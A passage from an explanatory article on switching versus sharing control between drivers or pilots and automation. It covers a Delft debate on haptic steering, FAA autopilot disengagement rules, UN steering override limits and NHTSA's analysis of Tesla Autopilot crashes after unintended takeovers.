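De Winter replies that such an untimely failure is rare and that sharing brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator study on a narrow road, haptic sharing reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. The drivers also went faster with it, at 113.3 instead of 105.7 kilometres an hour, which used up some of the safety margin. When the driver and motor steer the same way, the forces can be too weak to feel, so the driver may be unsure whether the system is on. If the driver tries to change lanes while the software steers to stay in the lane, their steering forces oppose each other.

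De Winter's strongest example is emergency steering. In another simulator study, the automation either swerved correctly around a pedestrian or, as a test, steered into oncoming traffic. With switching, the software disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and dangerously in 1%. Using the study's collision rates, he expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with switching, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Keeping the driver involved also preserves the driver's errors. The estimate leaves out cases in which the automation does nothing. The study tested these too, and switching then caused more collisions than haptic sharing, presumably because the driver's wheel had no effect.

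Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the argument, since they act only when a person no longer has time to act. De Winter objects that this removes the best counterexample. Automatic emergency braking works well as a switch, but this doesn't show that switching suits ordinary driving. Almost any driver would want to brake in the situations where it acts, so there is little disagreement, and it lasts only a moment, so the driver has little time to lose track of the road.

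Petermeijer, the third author, proposes choosing between switching and sharing control according to how complex the surroundings are and how much notice the automation can give. Switching suits simple surroundings where the car can warn the driver early. Sharing suits more complex ones, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel when something goes wrong. In the most complex traffic, the driver should steer alone. The Mercedes-Benz system described in the paper is an example of switching. It lets drivers look away from the road, but only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and it gives 10 seconds' notice. To give that much notice, the car has to foresee a problem 167 metres ahead at 60 kilometres an hour, and 333 metres ahead at 120.

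Abbink's position is compatible with this agreement, because he prefers switching once a manufacturer is prepared to take responsibility while the automation drives. The boundaries between the three zones are still hypothetical, and the authors expect them to move as automation improves. One test-track study compared switched and shared control using the same steering algorithm, which took the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. In the switched version, drivers turned the automation off by taking over, while in the shared version they corrected it against a counter-torque. Drivers preferred sharing under these conditions. Petermeijer warns that a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else, and sees little evidence so far that physical involvement keeps drivers alert over long periods.

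### Limits on the jump in aircraft

A single aviation rule addresses both the jump and the unprepared pilot. The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* sets the US requirements for autopilots on transport-category aircraft, which include airliners. It limits transients, which are disturbances in the controls or flight path not caused by the crew's inputs or by outside conditions such as gusts. If a pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the nose up, even an abrupt climb is not a transient, but a lurch caused by the disconnection itself is.

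Turning the system on, switching between its modes, or disengaging it under normal conditions must cause no more than a minor transient. A minor transient may slightly increase the crew's workload or cause passengers some discomfort, but it must not significantly reduce safety margins. In rare or abnormal conditions, the rule allows disengagement to cause a significant transient, which may include non-fatal injuries, but the pilots must still be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

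The limits are given in words, not as a number like the 9 metres per second squared at which one of Franka's robot arms aborts its motion. A verbal limit can cover aircraft of very different sizes and takes account of what the crew has to do afterwards, but a manufacturer and a regulator may disagree about where "minor" ends.

To keep pilots aware of what the autopilot is doing, the rule also requires that each pilot get a visible and audible warning when it disengages, distinct from every other cockpit warning. The displays must show the current mode, any mode that is armed to start later, and any mode that the system has changed to by itself. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, since the system may have left the mode that the pilot selected. Each pilot must also have a control on the control wheel for quickly disconnecting the autopilot.

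A pilot who pushes against an autopilot without disconnecting it can leave the aircraft dangerously out of trim, meaning out of balance. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, listed such interactions among the problems with the earlier standards. If the pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot acts to hold it up, the autopilot may gradually tilt the horizontal tail to counter the push, and the pilot's own force hides the growing imbalance. The tail accumulates a correction much as the integral term of a valve controller does during manual control. When the pilot lets go or the autopilot disconnects, the nose can pitch up sharply. The present rule requires that an autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew applies force against it.

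The FAA adopted these requirements in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), for new designs and significant changes to existing ones. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA knew of no business jet crashes related to these systems, but it did know of four incidents involving autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures that could easily have become accidents.

### How hard the driver has to push

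Drivers take over mainly by turning the wheel, so the force that counts as a takeover works like a joystick's activity threshold. UN Regulation 79 covers steering, and many countries apply it. Its 2008 text, reproduced on EUR-Lex, provides that the driver can override steering assistance, including lane keeping, at any time "by deliberate action", for example to avoid something unexpected.

A later amendment by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these rules, limits the force needed to override an emergency steering system to 50 newtons at the steering wheel. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, like the one in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator, that is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, nearly five times van Dintel's takeover threshold of 2 newton-metres. Because the limit is only a maximum, it protects drivers who are trying to take over but does not prevent accidental takeovers.

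Changing the threshold to reduce one risk increases the other. With a low threshold, a driver who shifts in the seat or reaches for a drink may switch off the automated steering. A high threshold makes accidental takeovers rarer, but the driver has to push hard against the motor until the system disengages. If the motor's resistance vanishes at that moment, nothing opposes the driver's push, and the car can swerve further than the driver intended. Reducing the motor's torque gradually over a short period would lessen the swerve.

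Newer UN rules treat assistance and automation separately. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist a driver, while its *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which the activated system has primary control of the car. This matches the Delft debate's distinction between a driver who has to supervise and one who may hand over the task.

### Crashes after a takeover that the driver did not notice

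The best evidence of accidental takeovers on real roads comes from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a combination of lane centring (Autosteer) and cruise control that the driver must supervise. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. About half of them were unrelated, were another driver's fault or lacked enough data. NHTSA sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

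| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver's steering unintentionally switched off Autosteer, and the car left the road | 111 |

In the last group, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, apparently without meaning to take over or without realising it. Autosteer switched off, leaving the driver in sole charge of the steering, but the cruise control stayed on. In the arbitration formula, α fell from 1 to 0 for steering and stayed at 1 for speed. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override.

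Even a small heading error can take a car out of its lane in that time. A car travelling at 30 metres a second and pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane drifts sideways at about half a metre a second. If it starts 90 centimetres from the lane marking, it crosses the line after 1.7 seconds. The steering angle barely changes at the handover, so the car does not jerk, and the handover would score very well on any measure of command jump. The fault is one of mode awareness, and a gentler transfer would make it harder to notice.

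These crashes were mostly less severe than the frontal ones. NHTSA recorded no fatal crashes among the 111, compared with 13 among the 211 frontal crashes. In the frontal crashes, the drivers had often failed to take over. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of them, and in 59 of those an attentive driver could have seen it at least 5 seconds before the impact. Van Dintel's drivers got about as much notice in the shorter condition, but they also heard a beep.

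The counts cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA notes that Tesla does not learn of every crash that happens with Autopilot on, because its cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. The investigation also covers the period before Tesla's December 2023 recall, which was meant to improve how the system keeps drivers attentive.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering by hand, and switched Autosteer off when they persisted. NHTSA concluded that this could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. The other systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

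Automatic resumption would protect a driver who nudges the wheel by accident, because the car resumes lane keeping within moments. But it treats a lack of steering as a request for the automation to continue, as SAPS does when a person lets go of the joystick. If a driver moves over to give a cyclist more room and then relaxes their grip, the car may steer back towards the centre of the lane while the cyclist is still alongside.
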